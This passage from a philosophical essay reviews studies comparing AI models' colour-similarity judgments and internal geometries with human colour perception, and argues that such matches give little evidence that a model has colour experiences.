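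The models' agreement with CIELAB for these descriptions scored between 0 and 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was highest in the early and middle layers and fell sharply towards the last layer, where the model predicts the next word. The geometries for different languages agreed with each other much better, scoring from 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that different languages partly share, but not the geometry of colour perception.

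CIELAB only approximates human judgments. In the GPT-4 study, the program could match only four of CIELAB's 93 colours with people's, so even a model with exactly the human structure would not fit CIELAB perfectly. This probably doesn't explain scores as low as these, since CIELAB still correlated at 0.71 with the human ratings. A bigger uncertainty is that the models read one description at a time and did not compare colours. GPT-4 might also work out similarities only when asked, without keeping the colours arranged in a human-like space.

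### Models that learn from images

Models that also learn from images can rate pictures directly. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and several other models rate 64,620 pairs of rock photographs. They made an eight-dimensional space from each model's ratings and compared it with dimensions of human perception. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for how red or green the rocks were. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 0.75 for redness or greenness. GPT-4o reached 0.80 when its space had ten dimensions, though the two extra dimensions also made a good fit easier to find.

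Spaces built from the ratings of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 4, predicted how people sorted rocks into categories better than a space built from human ratings did. This is less surprising given that most pairs had only one or two human ratings, while GPT-4o's ratings were weighted averages of its possible answers. Sanders and colleagues built these spaces from the models' stated ratings, although they describe their method as probing the models' internal geometry. When they used activations from two image-processing programs instead, the correlation for red and green was below 0.1.

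Newer models do not always agree better with people. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of how strongly people perceive things through each sense. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were, and every model differed from people more than people differed from one another. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested distances between models' activations against people's comparisons and found that text-only models agreed with people 57 to 69 per cent of the time, while models that handled both text and images agreed 52 to 57 per cent of the time.

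Which model seems most human also depends on the test. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared the activations of eleven image-processing models with a map of 86 overlapping colour categories, based on a survey of 2,496 people. Two *masked autoencoders*, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, matched the human map best, with a correlation of 0.67. No other model did better than 0.58. Yet Igali and Shamoi report that in a study of 16 networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, CLIP, a model that learns from pictures with captions, best matched people's similarity judgments. CLIP's fit to the colour categories varied with how the colours were presented. One version scored 0.40 with flat patches and 0.56 with shaded balls.

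The masked autoencoders weaken the suspicion that artificial systems match people only by copying what people say, because they are trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, which doesn't require words. But people took the pictures, using cameras that record three colour channels to suit human eyes, so the data may already have contained part of the human structure.

Some researchers expect different models to arrive at the same geometry as they improve. Huh and colleagues named this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024. If it is right, a match between a model's geometry and people's might show only that both have found an efficient way to represent the same world.

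*Alignment and Refinement*, a conference abstract by Gokan and Shapiro (2026), provides limited support. They studied 21 image-processing networks, some of which had also learned from language. In the first layer, both kinds converged on colour categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow, although networks of one design had different categories. Language sharpened existing distinctions but added no new ones. Hering's basic colours for human vision include red, green and blue, so networks can share categories that differ from human ones.

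### From a match to an experience

There is good evidence that GPT-4's judgments of the colours in Kawakita and colleagues' study agree with people's. The evidence about internal geometry is mixed and comes from other models. There is even less evidence that this geometry plays the same role in a model as in a person.

Loyola and colleagues trained simple programs to perform colour tasks using a model's activations. The programs tended to perform better with layers that fitted CIELAB more closely, with a correlation of 0.70, and reached 96.7 per cent on one task where the fit was best. This shows that the activations contain the information needed for the tasks, but not that the model uses it.

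Models that match human similarity judgments equally well can still differ internally. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) found that a range of image-processing models agreed closely with people's fine-grained similarity judgments, but this agreement did not predict how well people could learn what made a model's individual features respond. Igali and Shamoi likewise found that models trained with language encoded the colour of the main object in a picture better than the colour of the background, while masked autoencoders encoded both about equally well. People experience the background's colour too, but they also use colour to find objects, so it is not obvious which kind of model uses colour more as people do.

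None of these studies provides evidence that a system has experiences. A match would be evidence of experience only if it were more likely in a system with experiences than in one without. GPT-4 learned from text full of human comparisons, so its ratings would probably resemble people's whether or not it has experiences. A mismatch would be equally weak evidence that a system lacks experiences, since colour-blind people, who certainly have them, also failed to match the colour-typical group.

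A defender of artificial experience could reply that people also learn words such as "similar" from others, yet we don't dismiss their judgments as copying. But we have other reasons to think that people have experiences, including the likeness of their brains and bodies to our own. A person can also compare two shades that nobody has described to her. GPT-4 may be able to do the same with unfamiliar hex codes, but it could be applying a general rule learned from the codes in its training data, which needn't involve seeing anything.

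Even if a system had experiences, a structural match with human experience might not settle what their qualities are. Someone who thinks experience has content beyond its structure can suppose that the system's colour experiences have unfamiliar qualities arranged in the human pattern, just as a man might experience blue when he looks at lemons. Ruling this out requires the individuation claim, which a match can't establish. The individuation claim also doesn't show that the system has experiences.

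### Which structure belongs to the system?

So far we have assumed that we know which of a model's structures to compare with human experience. With people, we can point to two colour chips and ask how alike they look. Kleiner argues that this method fails for language models as well as for bats, because the models do not use language as we do. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that pointing to a sample explains the word "sepia" only to someone who already knows that it is a colour word.

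If we can't point, we can say only that some relation among the system's experiences has a certain pattern. Newman's objection then applies fully, because some such relation always exists if there are enough items. A language model also contains many structures. Loyola and colleagues found a different geometry in each layer, and GPT-4's ratings might not match any of its layers. If researchers may pick whichever structure fits, it means little to say that the system's experience has the structure of human colour experience.

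Kleiner does not explain how language models' use of language differs from ours, and this part of his argument is questionable. GPT-4 seems to classify "sepia" as a colour word, and its similarity ratings closely match people's. A user can also show a picture of two colour chips to a model that accepts images. But when we point to chips for another person, we rely on her having an experience of them that she can attend to, and whether a model has such an experience is in dispute. Pointing to the chips identifies the colours we are asking about, but not which of the model's internal relations, if any, is the similarity it experiences between them.

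The structuralist's best reply is to identify a relation by its effects instead of by pointing. Shoemaker defined likeness between experiences by its effect on beliefs, and a similar definition can work for a model. Suppose an engineer shifts one layer's activations for orange towards those for green. If the model then rates orange as more like green, and larger shifts have larger effects, the distances in that layer help to produce its ratings. An arbitrary pairing of activations would not pass this test. Engineers can change a model's activations far more precisely than neuroscientists can change a brain, so in this respect the relevant structure should be easier to identify in a model than in a person.

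This answers Newman's objection for the activations, because the claim that the relation producing these ratings has the human pattern could be false. Several layers might pass the test, but structuralists can treat them as parts of one larger causal structure. They still have to explain why this is a structure of *experience*. Kleiner's own solution doesn't help them, because it requires the system to experience a corresponding relation and so assumes that the system has experiences.

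Someone who accepts the ontological claim can go further and say that any system with the right causal organisation has colour experience. But the organisation that matters in people probably includes much more than judgments of similarity. For example, bright light dazzles them, and colours help them find ripe fruit and notice when a friend looks ill. A model that rates hex codes has almost none of this. So even the theory most favourable to artificial experience gives us a reason to doubt that GPT-4 experiences red, however well its ratings of 93 colours match ours.
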